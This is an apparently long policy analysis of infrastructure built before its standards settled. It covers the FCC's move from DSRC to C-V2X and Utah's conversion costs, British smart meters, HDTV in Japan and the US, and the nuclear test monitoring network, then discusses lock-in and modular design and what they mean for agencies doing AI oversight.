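By the time of the proposal, DSRC had a competitor, C-V2X, which the group that writes mobile-phone standards had begun work on in 2015. Despite its name, cellular V2X lets cars send safety messages directly to one another without needing a phone network. A separate mode uses the network for other information. In November 2018 an association of car, technology and telecommunications companies asked the FCC to let C-V2X use part of the DSRC band.

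### Wi-Fi takes most of the band

Wi-Fi companies also wanted the band. In November 2020 the FCC gave the lower 45 MHz to Wi-Fi and other unlicensed devices and kept the upper 30 MHz for vehicles. DSRC users had to move into the upper part by July 2022. After a further transition, C-V2X would be the only system allowed there.

According to the official summary in the Federal Register (2021), the FCC preferred C-V2X because it judged that the newer system had a longer range, was more reliable and coped better with interference. It also noted that new cars already had cellular chips and that many carmakers were moving towards C-V2X. Several state and local agencies asked the FCC to test both systems with the Department of Transportation first, but the FCC refused because it did not want further delay.

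The FCC estimated that the Wi-Fi part of the decision would bring benefits of $17.2 billion. Together with a neighbouring band, the 45 MHz would give Wi-Fi several extra channels, including one of the widest kind. The FCC calculated that this would increase Wi-Fi traffic by 8.4%. It multiplied the extra traffic by the average revenue that internet providers earn per gigabyte, added up the years 2023 to 2025, and discounted the total at 7% a year. (Its 2024 order gives the period as 2022 to 2025.)

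This is a rough way to value Wi-Fi, because a household on a flat monthly fee pays nothing extra for another gigabyte. The result also varies widely with the assumptions. Using other revenue data raised it to $34.8 billion, while assuming traffic growth of only 1% and the lowest price reduced it to $2 billion. Even $2 billion is about four times what it would cost existing users to move, which the Department of Transportation estimated at a little over $500 million.

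The FCC thought $500 million was too high, partly because it included the cost of replacing DSRC with C-V2X. It excluded that cost on the grounds that the market was already forcing the change. That reasoning is hard to accept in the case of an agency like Utah's, which had working radios and would have kept them if the FCC had let it. The FCC also excluded past spending on research and trials, which is easier to justify because no decision could recover that money.

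It counted no loss of safety either, because it believed 30 MHz was enough for the main crash warnings. The $17.2 billion is therefore an estimate of what Wi-Fi would gain and doesn't measure which car radio was better.

Transport agencies objected mainly to losing the 45 MHz. They argued that the remaining 30 MHz would be too little for systems still under development, and that Wi-Fi devices on adjacent frequencies would interfere with safety messages. The Institute of Transportation Engineers warned that cars would probably lose advanced uses such as coordinating their manoeuvres. The Utah Department of Transportation (2021) complained that the FCC had chosen "to diminish our capabilities to save lives in favor of faster internet".

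The car industry offered to install five million radios within five years if the FCC kept the whole band for vehicles. The FCC replied that it could not enforce the promise, and that five million was a modest number. Even if all five million had gone into cars, fewer than 2% of American vehicles would have had one, and about one in 3,000 encounters between vehicles would have involved two equipped ones.

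### The court ruling and the long wait for rules

Two transport associations, one representing state highway officials, took the FCC to court to get the 45 MHz back. They asked the judges to leave the FCC's choice of C-V2X in place, so they were not defending DSRC.

The associations lost on 12 August 2022. Walker (2022), in *Intelligent Transportation Society of America v. Federal Communications Commission*, wrote for the court that Congress had told the FCC only to consider the needs of connected vehicles, so the agency could change its mind if it gave good reasons. Two facts particularly hurt their case. The original band plan had set aside only 20 of the 75 MHz for safety, and in 2017 the Department of Transportation had found that systems able to prevent a large share of crashes might need only 10 MHz. By the time of the ruling, the executive branch, including the department, was also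 defending the FCC's order.

The ruling offers little reassurance to anyone who builds on a government licence. The FCC may not revoke a licence without cause or change it fundamentally, but Walker explained that it may make changes that force the holder to buy new technology, as long as the holder can still provide essentially the same services.

States still could not install C-V2X freely, because the FCC had chosen the technology without finishing its technical rules. In December 2021 a group of carmakers, equipment firms and states asked for a waiver to start early. ITS Digest's *FCC Announces Connected Vehicle Spectrum Waiver* names Ford, Audi, Jaguar Land Rover, Utah and Virginia among them. The FCC agreed some 16 months later, on 24 April 2023, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *FCC Approves C-V2X Technology for Connected Vehicles Ahead of Final ITS Rules* (2023). The US Department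 of Transportation welcomed the waiver because it gave industry the certainty to bring C-V2X to market.

The final rules took longer still. Leonard (2021), an engineer at Utah's transport department, told colleagues in November 2021 that they might arrive in summer 2022 and that DSRC would probably end in mid-2024. The FCC adopted the rules in November 2024, so an official who decided to wait for them at the time of Leonard's talk would have waited three years instead of the expected delay of less than one. In the meantime, a state could keep using radios that the FCC had promised to ban, apply for a waiver or do nothing.

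The FCC's final rules, *Use of the 5.850-5.925 GHz Band* (2024), gave DSRC users two years from the rules' official publication to convert to C-V2X or stop operating. The FCC's *Wireless Telecommunications Bureau and Public Safety and Homeland Security Bureau Provide Guidance* (2025) set the deadline at 14 December 2026. New licences have covered only C-V2X since February 2025.

Utah had asked for compensation from the companies and users who would benefit from the extra Wi-Fi. It cited a precedent from the 1990s, when the FCC cleared another band for mobile phones and a third party collected fees from manufacturers to pay for moving the existing users. Opponents replied that unlicensed users had never had to pay in such cases, and that it would be unreasonable to charge everyone who bought a Wi-Fi router. The FCC sided with the opponents. It added that no licence holder owns its frequency,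 that the move to C-V2X had already begun, and that agencies had had long enough to fit the new equipment into their normal budgets.

This may be sound law, but unfortunately it gives state officials a reason to wait next time. The first states to build had bought the only kind of radio the rules allowed, with encouragement and often money from the federal government. When the rules changed, those states had to pay, while states that had waited paid nothing.

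### What the change cost Utah

Utah's June 2021 filing is unusually detailed. The state had invested $2.3 million in DSRC since 2015, and its first sites began operating in 2017. By 2021 it had DSRC equipment at 131 junctions and in 102 fleet vehicles, and it planned to convert this equipment to C-V2X as follows.

| Task | Cost | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Planning and management | $82,400 | Throughout |
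| Procurement and testing | $91,800 | 16 months |
| New radios | $878,500 | 4 months for delivery |
| Software changes | $70,200 | 1 month |
| Installation and checks | $389,100 | 4 months |
| Total | $1,512,000 | 25 months |

The conversion would cost about two-thirds as much as Utah had invested in DSRC. New radios made up 58% of the cost, at $4,195 per roadside unit and $3,225 per vehicle. These C-V2X radios were much more expensive than the DSRC radios they replaced.

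Starting again would have cost Utah more. The Utah Department of Transportation expected to keep the wiring, power supplies, mounting brackets, vehicle antennas and much of the original design work. The message formats also stayed the same, because a description of a junction or a car's movements has the same content whichever radio sends it. But DSRC and C-V2X prepare and transmit messages differently, so engineers had to change the software around the radio, load it onto every new unit and give each unit a new network address.

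Utah was asking for compensation when it compiled these figures, so it had a reason to overstate them. Still, the itemised prices add up, and the state left out any improvements it planned to make at the same time. It also conceded that it would be fair to deduct something for the years it had already used the old radios.

That deduction would now be large. Utah expected the equipment to last ten years. Its oldest radios, if still in place, will be more than nine years old in December 2026, so they would soon have needed replacing anyway. A radio installed in 2020 would be retired about four years early. The FCC's slowness caused problems for states that wanted to buy new equipment, but it greatly reduced the value of the old equipment that owners had to throw away.

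Physical work took up little of the schedule. Utah could replace ten roadside units a week, but it needed ten months to write specifications, get approval from two state agencies, invite bids and negotiate contracts, then six months to test samples from the successful suppliers. It also needed funding, which would not arrive until July if requested the previous August. Because these steps could not all overlap, Utah expected the whole process to take at least 30 months.

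Thirty months is longer than the FCC's two-year transition, though Utah supported that period as long as agencies began before the final order. Utah itself had begun in mid-2020, months before the FCC chose C-V2X, because it suspected the FCC would do so. A state that waited for the final rules in November 2024 and then took 30 months would finish in about May 2027, five months after its DSRC licences ended.

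Tennessee's planned costs are less certain. The USDOT's *Replacing DSRC Roadside Units With C-V2X Units on a 28-Mile Section* (2025) puts the cost of replacing 125 DSRC units on a motorway near Nashville at about $1.8 million, or $14,400 each, but a table on the same page gives $950,000, or $7,600 each, for the same upgrade. The lower figure looks more typical because it is closer to Utah's, which was roughly $9,000 per roadside site after subtracting vehicle radios. The higher one may include work that the table lists elsewhere.

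Utah's costs also give a rough check on the national total. The state expected to pay about $6,500 per radio, including labour and planning, and at that price, replacing all the DSRC radios that state officials counted in 2020 would cost about $140 million. Other agencies might pay more, especially those with scattered fleets or less experience, but the figure supports the FCC's view that $500 million was high. It also suggests that the federal government had spent most of its $1 billion on something other than the radios that had to be replaced.

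### Sites with both radios

Utah had another 69 junctions with dual-mode units, which contain both a DSRC and a C-V2X radio. They were not part of the $1.5 million conversion because they already had C-V2X radios.

In the previous section's terms, these units contained a real option, because Utah had paid in advance for a second radio and could change standards without replacing the unit. Utah described its purpose differently. The Utah Department of Transportation told the FCC that it began installing the units in April 2020 to find out how well C-V2X worked, because it felt that nobody had published unbiased data. It still preferred DSRC, and it objected when the FCC treated such trials as proof that the states were already moving to C-V2X.

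The units would probably have been a good purchase even without the learning. By the rule for when flexibility pays, if conversion costs $9,000 a site and DSRC has an even chance of losing, a dual-mode unit is worth up to about $4,500 more than an ordinary one. By April 2020 DSRC was more likely than not to lose. The FCC had already proposed to give C-V2X most of the remaining vehicle band and was asking whether DSRC should keep any of it.

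Maryland ran a smaller trial of the same idea. According to the USDOT's 2023 cost summary, one junction with a dual-mode unit and cameras to detect pedestrians cost $84,000, including a year's maintenance. Much of that went on design, staff time and other equipment. A new C-V2X radio at Utah's price would be 5% of the total, which suggests that converting a site can be fairly cheap even if building it was expensive.

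A dual-mode unit protects its owner only against a rival standard that its designers know about. An agency that built in 2012 could not have bought a unit that supported both DSRC and C-V2X, because C-V2X did not exist.

### Europe and China

The European Commission favoured the other standard. In 2019 it adopted a rule for connected vehicles that preferred Europe's version of the Wi-Fi-based system. The member states' governments rejected the rule that July, leaving the EU without a legally preferred radio. By late 2020, according to the Federal Register, the EU was exploring how to accommodate C-V2X.

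China adopted C-V2X, the newer system, instead of DSRC, and the FCC cited this as one sign that the world was moving towards it. Chinese carmakers and cities therefore had a clearer signal of what to buy than those in Europe. But a government's choice of standard is not evidence that the radios prevent crashes or that drivers want them. The FCC observed that connected vehicles seemed to have fallen short of their promise in other countries as well as the United States.

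### Why DSRC failed

The FCC's decision to fix a standard in 2003, years before anyone had a large system to test, does not explain well why carmakers failed to adopt DSRC. Nobody began developing C-V2X until 2015, so carmakers had a single standard with no direct rival for 12 years and still did not use it. DSRC also worked well enough for Utah to want to keep it. If the FCC had left the choice open, carmakers would have had to guess which radio others would install, and they would probably have moved even more slowly.

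Fixing the standard in law made it harder to replace. C-V2X firms needed a waiver or a new rule before they could sell a competing product for the band, whereas the makers of Blu-ray players could simply start selling theirs. The final rules came in 2024, six years after the C-V2X firms' first request. The FCC could have reserved the band for vehicle safety without specifying a radio standard, or set a date to review its choice.

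Weak demand explains more of DSRC's early failure. Radar and cameras help a driver even if no other car has them, and carmakers have used them for the emergency braking and lane warnings that the FCC once expected from DSRC. Even licence holders showed little interest. As of February 2025, 82 of the FCC's 124 licence holders had missed the 2022 deadline to confirm that they had left the lower part of the band. The FCC thought many of the 82 probably had no radios there.

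But low sales do not prove that the system had little value. When a product is useful only if many people have it, each person may sensibly refuse to buy it even if everyone would be better off with it. This is the best argument for NHTSA's mandate, which came 14 years after the FCC fixed the standard. If NHTSA had acted in 2008, millions of cars might have had DSRC before C-V2X existed, and the FCC would have found it much harder to switch. Because DSRC never reached the public, nobody can tell whether acting earlier would have saved lives or locked the country into an inferior radio that cameras were about to make unnecessary.

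The FCC stopped waiting for DSRC when it did because others wanted the frequencies. It had been considering whether to let Wi-Fi into the band since 2013, which must have made carmakers more cautious about a radio that depended on those frequencies. By 2020 the change had the support of the cable industry, companies such as Facebook and Broadcom, and the campaign group Public Knowledge, which later praised the FCC for refusing to go on "bankrolling the auto industry's speculation". Demand for the band explains the loss of the 45 MHz better than it explains the end of DSRC. The FCC could have given the remaining 30 MHz to DSRC, but it chose C-V2X because it thought the technology was better and the industry preferred it.

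These causes probably worked together. Drivers had little reason to be the first to buy the radios, and NHTSA did not require them while DSRC was the only candidate. The band therefore stayed nearly empty, which made it easy for Wi-Fi companies to claim. It also meant that few DSRC users were there to defend the old standard when a new one appeared.

### How far the case applies to AI oversight

DSRC failed mainly because a radio is useful only if there are other radios to communicate with. That problem is a poor guide to whether an early evaluation facility would fail, because a laboratory that tests AI models can find a dangerous flaw even if no other country has a laboratory. An incident database is somewhat more like DSRC, since its value depends on how many people report to it, but even a single report can reveal a serious fault.

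The contest between the radios also had two known candidates and a regulator that could end it. Utah needs to convert once, while an AI testing laboratory may have to change its methods with every generation of models, and it cannot buy the equivalent of a dual-mode unit for tests that nobody has invented. Utah's conversion cost is also a poor guide to what a laboratory would spend, since a laboratory can keep most of its staff and computers when its tests change. Utah's 16 months of procurement and testing may be more relevant, since an AI agency that buys equipment through ordinary government procurement will go through many of the same steps.

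Utah was right to build when it did if better bus services and clearer winter roads before the switch were worth more than the $1.5 million, even though it chose the losing standard. The state reported "measured, positive results every day" from its buses and ploughs but put no monetary value on them, so we cannot tell from this case whether building early was a mistake.

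## Other infrastructure built before its standards settled

The American road agencies that installed DSRC were left with a radio technology that lost to its rival, but other infrastructure built early has had different results. Britain installed millions of smart energy meters before it had finished the standard that would let every energy company use them, and later fixed most of them remotely. Japan launched high-definition television with an analogue system that digital broadcasting soon made obsolete, while the United States moved more slowly and went straight to digital. Governments also built a worldwide network for detecting nuclear tests under a treaty that has not entered into force, and the network has recorded all six of North Korea's announced tests.

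### British smart meters

A smart meter records a home's gas or electricity use every half-hour and sends the readings to the energy supplier. In 2008 the British government announced that it would require suppliers to install smart meters. A few suppliers had already started, with meters that worked in different ways. The government wanted any supplier to be able to operate a meter that a competitor had installed, which needed a common standard and a central network to carry the data.

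In 2011 the British government decided to roll out smart meters before the technical standards or the central communications network existed. *Rolling out smart meters* (2018), a report by the National Audit Office, Parliament's spending watchdog, describes a two-stage plan. Suppliers would first install a simpler generation of meters using their own communications systems, then move to a second generation by June 2014, once the central network was running. When the energy department finalised the first standard in December 2012, it already accepted that a second would have to follow.

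The network and the second standard were far more complicated than the government or the bidders had expected, and no home got a second-generation meter until July 2017. Suppliers kept installing first-generation meters. By June 2018 they had installed 12.5 million of these, compared with 5.4 million in the 2013 business case, but only 10,000 second-generation meters, compared with a forecast of about 23 million.

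When a customer changed supplier, the new supplier often could not communicate with the smart meter, because each company had paid for its own communications system and manufacturers had interpreted the first standard in different ways. The meter still measured energy, but someone had to read it manually. The National Audit Office found that about 70% of first-generation meters would lose their smart functions in this way, and that about 943,000 were already working as ordinary meters in June 2018.

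This threatened one of the programme's aims, to encourage people to shop around for energy. The competition regulator thought some customers would stay with their supplier to keep their meters working. In a survey, 22% of homes with a first-generation meter had changed supplier in the past year, compared with 17% of homes with a traditional one. But people who accept a new meter early may also be keener than most to find a better deal, so the survey doesn't show whether the meters discouraged switching.

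The National Audit Office criticised the department for speeding up the rollout without assessing whether this was worth the cost. The largest benefits were expected between 2020 and 2050, from an electricity system that adjusts demand to suit wind and solar power. Once installation had begun, the department could not stop it without disrupting the supply chain. If second-generation meters were delayed, its contingency plan was to install more first-generation ones. The department could have set a trigger point for a review, such as when the number of first-generation meters reached the expected 5.4 million.

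The department had always intended to connect the older meters to the central network. Officials repeatedly told ministers that this would happen in 2018, but did not mention in writing how difficult it would be until March of that year. The network's operator, the Data Communications Company (DCC), had to find a way to translate its messages into a format the older meters could process, while meeting extra security requirements. According to DCC's *10 million first-generation (SMETS1) meters are now interoperable*, the first small batches moved to the network in August 2019. *Smart Meter Statistics in Great Britain* explains that DCC enrolled the meters remotely, so customers did not have to do anything.

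By May 2023 DCC had connected 11 million meters and about 4 million remained, although the government had wanted all of them connected by the end of 2022. The National Audit Office's *Update on the rollout of smart meters* (2023) reported that technical limitations might prevent more than 500,000 from being connected. DCC later said it had successfully moved 12.29 million, or about four-fifths of the total. At the end of August 2025, roughly 97,000 meters could still be moved, and DCC planned the final transfers for late September (DCC, 2025). It has since confirmed that the work is complete.

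Even so, many smart meters still do not work as intended. The number operating as ordinary meters peaked at about 4.6 million at the end of 2020 and fell to 3 million by March 2023. *Smart meters in Great Britain, quarterly update June 2026* (2026) reports 3.1 million in June 2026, or 8% of all smart meters. These totals cover both generations of meter and include faults unrelated to changing supplier, such as a poor signal, so they reflect the whole system's reliability more than the success of the rescue.

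### Whether the early meters were worth it

In 2019 the government estimated that the whole rollout would cost £13.5 billion and bring benefits of £19.5 billion by 2034, in 2011 prices. Suppliers pay most of the cost and pass at least some of it on to their customers. POST, Parliament's science and technology office, reports that DCC, which runs the central network, spent £751 million in 2024/25.

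Official figures allow a rough test of whether starting early was worthwhile. In 2018 large suppliers installed 4.9 million smart meters. At that rate, installing 12.5 million second-generation meters later instead would have taken about two and a half years. The department estimated at the time that each year of delay would reduce net benefits by £150 million, so waiting would have cost about £380 million. The National Audit Office calculated that replacing a tenth of the 12.5 million early meters would cost £140 million, which implies £1.4 billion for all of them. On these figures, starting early was worthwhile if no more than about 27% of the early meters had to be replaced prematurely.

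The department's 2019 analysis estimated a much higher cost of delay, about £490 million for a single year. At that rate, waiting would have cost about £1.25 billion, and starting early would have been worthwhile even if nearly nine in ten of the early meters had needed replacing. Neither calculation includes the cost of connecting the older meters to the network or the smart functions that customers lost in the meantime. The early start is therefore defensible, but largely because the remote connection worked, which nobody could be sure of in 2012.

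Another problem for the older meters is that Britain's mobile operators will switch off their 2G and 3G networks by the end of 2033. The Department for Energy Security and Net Zero's *Smart Metering Policy Framework* (2026) explains that a first-generation meter and its communications hub are a single device, so the supplier has to replace both. Second-generation meters have a separate hub, which an engineer can often replace without changing the meter. Since May 2026, the energy regulator, Ofgem, has required the larger suppliers to take all reasonable steps to replace the first-generation meters by 2033 (*Supplier Smart Metering Installation Targets*).

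The government expected meters to last 15 years, so one installed in late 2012 would be due for replacement in 2027, and one installed in 2018 in 2033. As with Utah's radios, the long delay in changing the system limited the waste by giving owners time to get most of the use out of their equipment.

### High-definition television in Japan and the United States

NHK, Japan's public broadcaster, began research on high-definition television in 1964. Its system, Hi-Vision, had a wider screen and 1,125 lines instead of the usual 525, but the full signal needed far more radio spectrum than an ordinary channel. In the early 1980s NHK's engineers developed a compression method called MUSE to fit the signal into one satellite channel. MUSE sent the detail in parts, which the television stored and combined into a complete picture over four passes. Stationary scenes looked very sharp, but moving objects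 lost some of their sharpness.

Studios and televisions processed the picture with digital circuits, but the signal between them was analogue. This was reasonable at the time, because an uncompressed digital signal would have needed about a billion bits per second, and many engineers thought that compressing it enough to fit a broadcast channel was a long way off.

NHK started daily test broadcasts of Hi-Vision, its analogue high-definition television system, in 1989 and expanded them to eight hours a day in November 1991. The first Hi-Vision sets cost several million yen, or tens of thousands of dollars, and few households bought one. In February 1994 a senior official at the broadcasting ministry suggested that Japan replace the analogue system with a digital one. Manufacturers who had invested in Hi-Vision protested, and the official withdrew the remark the next day. Japan launched digital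 high-definition broadcasts by satellite in December 2000 and ended the analogue service in 2007.

The transmission system and home decoders were then useless. But broadcasters could keep much of their studio equipment and their programmes, and many owners could attach a digital receiver to their old screen. Japanese companies went on to sell cameras and recorders to digital broadcasters abroad.

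The American process began in 1987, partly because broadcasters wanted to keep unused television channels that the FCC was considering giving to mobile radio users. They argued that they would need the space for high-definition television. The FCC set up an advisory committee, which received 23 proposals. In 1990 the FCC decided that any new service must fit into an ordinary 6 MHz channel and run alongside the existing service, so that old televisions would keep working.

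That June, General Instrument, a maker of cable and satellite television equipment, proposed an all-digital system. Several rivals soon switched to digital designs. After laboratory tests in 1991 and 1992, the committee ruled out the remaining analogue contender, a version of MUSE, but could not choose among the four digital systems. Their backers merged them into a single design in 1993. The FCC adopted a standard based on it in December 1996, and regular broadcasts started in late 1998. The compression reduced the picture data by a factor of about 50.

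Luck played a large part in this. The FCC did not open its inquiry to wait for digital television, and in 1986 the United States had supported Japan's system as an international studio standard. If General Instrument had needed another five years to develop its digital system, the committee would probably have recommended an analogue one, which American viewers would have had to replace.

But the FCC's rules helped it use that luck. It had not committed to a design, so a late entrant could still win. The 6 MHz limit favoured whoever could compress the picture most. A common laboratory tested working equipment, so the committee did not have to rely on the companies' promises. While the FCC waited, the contest gave companies a reason to produce the knowledge it needed, and they paid for most of the development themselves.

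The delay left viewers without sharper pictures for a few years. Japan's early start did not put it far behind, since its digital service began only two years after the American one. Waiting did not give the United States a permanent standard either. By 1999 some broadcasters were complaining that indoor aerials received the new signal badly, and they asked the FCC to permit a transmission method similar to Europe's, but it refused. In 2017 the FCC allowed stations to adopt a new standard that uses such a method, but existing televisions cannot receive it without an adapter.

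### The nuclear-test monitoring network

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which bans all nuclear explosions, opened for signature in September 1996. It cannot take effect until 44 named countries have ratified it, and nine ratifications are still missing. The United States and China signed but never ratified, North Korea never signed, and Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023. The signatories nevertheless began building the treaty's monitoring system straight away, because the system must be ready on the day the treaty takes effect.

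The full plan has 321 monitoring stations and 16 laboratories, and more than 300 of these 337 are working. Of the planned stations, 170 detect ground vibrations, 11 underwater sound, 60 very low-frequency sound in the air and 80 radioactive particles. Some of those 80 also detect radioactive gases. The organisation in Vienna that runs the network puts the cost of building it at about $1 billion and has an annual budget of roughly $130 million.

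North Korea's six nuclear explosions between 2006 and 2017 tested the network. The 2006 explosion was equivalent to less than 1,000 tonnes of TNT, and the network was little more than half built, but about 20 stations recorded it. In 2009, 61 stations recorded the explosion, and in 2013 more than 90 did. The network's data narrowed the location to an area of nearly 900 square kilometres in 2006 and less than 300 in 2009. The size of this area matters because the treaty limits an on-site inspection to 1,000 square kilometres.

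Ground vibrations can reveal an explosion, but proving that it was nuclear requires radioactive material. A station in Canada detected a trace of radioactive xenon about two weeks after the 2006 test, and one in Japan did so 55 days after the 2013 test. The network found none that it could link to the 2009 test. Xenon-133, one of the most useful forms, loses half its radioactivity in about five days, so the network is unlikely to detect it if the gas stays underground for long.

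National agencies such as the US Geological Survey also detected the tests with their own instruments, so governments would have known about them without the treaty's network. The network's main contribution was to give every member country the same data, including countries with no detection equipment of their own and those unwilling to rely on the US government's account.

Building early was fairly safe because the physics behind the measurements does not change. An underground explosion pushes rock outwards in all directions, while an earthquake makes two masses of rock slide past each other, so they produce different patterns of vibration. A weapon designer can't alter how rock carries these vibrations. A country can try to hide a test by exploding a small device in a large cavity, but physicists can estimate how much this would muffle the signal. They also had records from many of the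 more than 2,000 nuclear tests before 1996, and an international group of scientists had run trial networks since the 1980s.

Analysts did have to revise some of their methods. One standard check compares vibrations that travel through the Earth with those that travel along its surface, which are usually weak after an explosion. The surface vibrations from North Korea's early tests were stronger than expected, so the check separated the tests from earthquakes less clearly. Researchers adjusted the rule without having to rebuild any stations. Because the stations had recorded the ground's movement and not just a verdict of "explosion" or "earthquake", analysts could apply the new rule to old records.

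Nobody can demand an on-site inspection under the treaty until it takes effect, so the equipment and training for inspections have been used only in exercises. The monitoring stations, by contrast, supply data to tsunami warning centres, and they tracked radioactive material from the Fukushima nuclear accident in 2011.

### Comparing the cases

| Case | Speed of technical change | Cost of delay | What could be reused |
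|---|---|---|---|
| British smart meters | Moderate; the government was still writing the standard | Officially £150 million to £490 million a year | Most early meters, until about 2033 |
| Japanese analogue television | Fast; digital compression overtook it within a decade | Low; viewers still had ordinary television | Studio equipment, programmes and many screens |
| American digital television | Equally fast, but before any large investment | Low | Little to convert, because the FCC had waited |
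| Nuclear-test network | Slow for the physics, faster for computers | High; nobody can record a past explosion later | Nearly all stations and all their records |

Speed of change explains the contrast between television and the nuclear network well, but not what went wrong with the smart meters. They lost their functions because the government encouraged mass installation before it had completed the part that would connect them, not because a rival technology overtook them. An agency can reduce this kind of uncertainty by finishing its own design first, but planners in Tokyo could not have worked out when digital compression would be ready.

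The harm from delay matters just as much. Television viewers lost little by waiting, but without stations running in 2006, scientists could never have recorded that year's test. The smart meters fall in between, since a home that gets one later misses a few years of energy savings but can benefit from then on.

AI oversight faces rapid technical change, as television did, and the risk of losing records permanently, as the nuclear network did. None of the earlier cases faced both. People building AI oversight cannot rely on stable physics, but they can copy the practice of keeping detailed original records so that later analysts can apply better methods to them. In each case, how much could be reused depended largely on whether the short-lived parts were separate from the rest. For example, Japan could keep its cameras when the transmission system changed, whereas a British supplier has to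 replace a first-generation meter if its communications hub stops working.

### The selection problem

A handful of cases cannot show how often early building succeeds, because the cases that people write about are not typical. Suppose that governments build 100 systems before the standards settle, and 20 of them fail. If auditors and historians describe half of the failures but only one in sixteen of the successes, a reader will find ten failures and five successes, a failure rate of two-thirds when the true rate is one-fifth. Spectacular successes attract attention too, but a system that simply does its job may get little coverage outside its own annual reports. Aviation's incident reporting schemes, for example, help to prevent crashes but are far less well known than the crashes that still happen.

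Choosing cases because their outcomes differ, as with the meters, the televisions and the nuclear network, avoids a list of only disasters. But it can't show how common each outcome is, because whoever chooses the cases also sets the proportions.

These decisions are also hard to judge because nobody can see what the rejected choice would have produced. Britain didn't wait for second-generation meters, so the estimate of what waiting would have cost relies on the department's own model, which gave a figure more than three times higher in 2019 than in 2016. Nobody can say whether the United States would have had a better or worse television service if it had adopted Hi-Vision in 1988. Luck also affects results, so the outcome alone doesn't show whether a decision was sensible.

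Comparisons with other countries that faced the same choice help somewhat. European governments and manufacturers backed their own analogue high-definition television system, HD-MAC, and abandoned it in 1993, which suggests that Japan's mistake was easy to make with the information available. Sweden began installing smart electricity meters in 2003, while Germany chose to give them only to customers who were more likely to save money. But these countries also differ in how their energy companies work and how much power people use, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of timing.

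The cases are more reliable as evidence of how things can happen. One example is enough to show that a government can repair millions of devices remotely, or that an installation programme can become too costly to stop. An agency can make its own case more useful to others by recording, before it builds, what it expects the rejected options to cost and deliver. The British department did not do this when it decided to speed up its rollout, so its auditors had no original estimate to compare with the result.

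## Designs that can be changed later, and whether they are changed

Broadcasters in Japan and the operator of Britain's smart meter network each changed part of a system and kept the rest. An agency can plan for such changes from the start, but this usually costs extra, and the money is wasted if nobody makes the change when it is needed.

### Why early designs persist

Lock-in occurs when an early design persists because changing it would take its users too much money or effort. It can begin by accident. *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (Arthur, 1989) models people choosing between technologies that improve as more people adopt them, a property economists call increasing returns.

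Suppose testing laboratories choose, one after another, between two software packages, A and B. Half prefer A and half prefer B. A laboratory gets a benefit of 10 from its favourite and 8 from the other, plus 0.1 for every laboratory already using the package it picks, because more users mean more shared tools and more results to compare. At first, each laboratory takes its favourite. But if A happens to get more than 20 users ahead, the extra users add more than the 2 that B's supporters give up by choosing A, so every later laboratory chooses A and its lead keeps growing. If a few more of B's supporters had arrived early, B might have won instead.

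Arthur found that the winner of such a contest is not necessarily the better technology, and that ordinary knowledge of supply and demand is not enough to predict which will win. Standard taxes and subsidies do not easily dislodge the winner. Expectations can speed up the process, since a laboratory that thinks one technology will win has a reason to choose it before it is far ahead.

The usual example is the QWERTY keyboard, which the economic historian Paul David made famous. His *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY* (1985) attributed its survival to three conditions. The parts of the system have to match, as a typist's training has to match the machine. Each new user makes the design more valuable to the others. And the investment is hard to reverse, because a typist who has learned one layout cannot trade that skill for another. *Path Dependence*, an article on the economic history site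 EH.net, also applies these conditions to railway gauges.

Users may stay with an old standard even if all of them would prefer a new one. Farrell and Saloner (1985), in *Standardization, Compatibility, and Innovation*, found that this can happen when firms have incomplete information about one another. It does not happen if they want the same thing and know everything relevant about one another, because the first to switch can count on the rest to follow. For example, two laboratories might each gain 3 if both moved to a better test format, while one that moved alone would lose 5. Moving first is worthwhile only if the chance that the other will follow is above 62.5%. If both want to move but each puts that chance at 60%, neither does. They might avoid this by talking to each other.

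### How often the wrong design wins

The economists Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis doubted that any of this did much harm. In *The Fable of the Keys*, they reviewed typing experiments, ergonomic studies and the history of competition among early keyboards, and found virtually no evidence that QWERTY was worse than its best-known rival, the Dvorak layout. Margolis and Liebowitz (1998) later looked at private markets in general and found no empirical support for claims that an inferior technology had become locked in. The dispute had practical consequences because lawyers used the lock-in theory in competition cases. The best known was against Microsoft, as Liebowitz and Margolis (2013) recall in *The Troubled Path of the Lock-In Movement*.

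There is good reason to expect markets to escape the worst cases of lock-in. If a new keyboard made typists much faster, its manufacturer could pay to retrain them and still make a profit. If the improvement is worth less than the cost of switching, users are right to keep their old keyboards.

This is less reassuring for public infrastructure. Margolis and Liebowitz noted that less is known about lock-in outside markets. There is little profit in moving a government to better categories for AI incidents, and the law may forbid the alternative, as the FCC's rules did when they allowed only DSRC radios. But governments, unlike markets, can order everyone to switch at once, as Sweden did when it moved its traffic from the left side of the road to the right on a single morning in 1967.

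An agency therefore shouldn't try to avoid lock-in everywhere. A filing system that nobody will want to replace can safely become entrenched. The parts worth keeping flexible are those the agency will probably need to change and that would be expensive to change without preparation.

### Keeping the parts separate

One way to prepare is to divide the system into modules, parts that staff can replace without altering the rest. In an AI testing laboratory, the secure connection to a developer's model could be one module and the test questions another.

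Clark and Baldwin (2002), in *The Option Value of Modularity in Design*, treated each module as having its own option to upgrade. Their argument rests on the financial economist Robert Merton's theorem that a collection of separate options is worth at least as much as one option on the whole collection.

Suppose the laboratory develops a new connection and a new set of questions. Each is equally likely to be better than the old version by 10 or worse by 10, and the two outcomes are independent. If the parts are inseparable, the laboratory must adopt both or neither. It has a one-in-four chance of gaining 20 because both are better. If only one is better, the gain and the loss cancel out, and if both are worse, the laboratory keeps the old system. The option to upgrade is therefore worth 5 on average. If the parts are separate, the laboratory can adopt only those that are better. Each option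 is then worth 5 on average, and the two together are worth 10.

In symbols, if x and y are the improvements in the two parts,

`max(x, 0) + max(y, 0) ≥ max(x + y, 0)`

The two sides are equal whenever the parts improve together or get worse together. If that always happens, separating them gains nothing.

*Using the design structure matrix (DSM) and architecture options* compares one module of ten components with five modules of two, and gives the five a higher value. If improvements to the modules are independent and normally distributed, the total option value rises with the square root of the number of equal modules, so five are worth about 2.2 times as much as one. Each additional module adds less. Splitting one module into two raises the value by 41%, but going from nine to ten raises it by only 5%.

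These figures leave out the cost of making the parts separable, which Clark and Baldwin subtract from the combined value of the options. In the example with two parts, the laboratory should pay up to 5 to separate them. Clark and Baldwin also account for the cost of developing and trying new versions, and for a module's "visibility", meaning how far other parts depend on its details. Test questions have low visibility, since staff can replace them without changing anything else. The code that identifies each AI model in an agency's records has high visibility because contracts, databases and published reports may all use it, so the option to change it is worth little even if a better code comes along.

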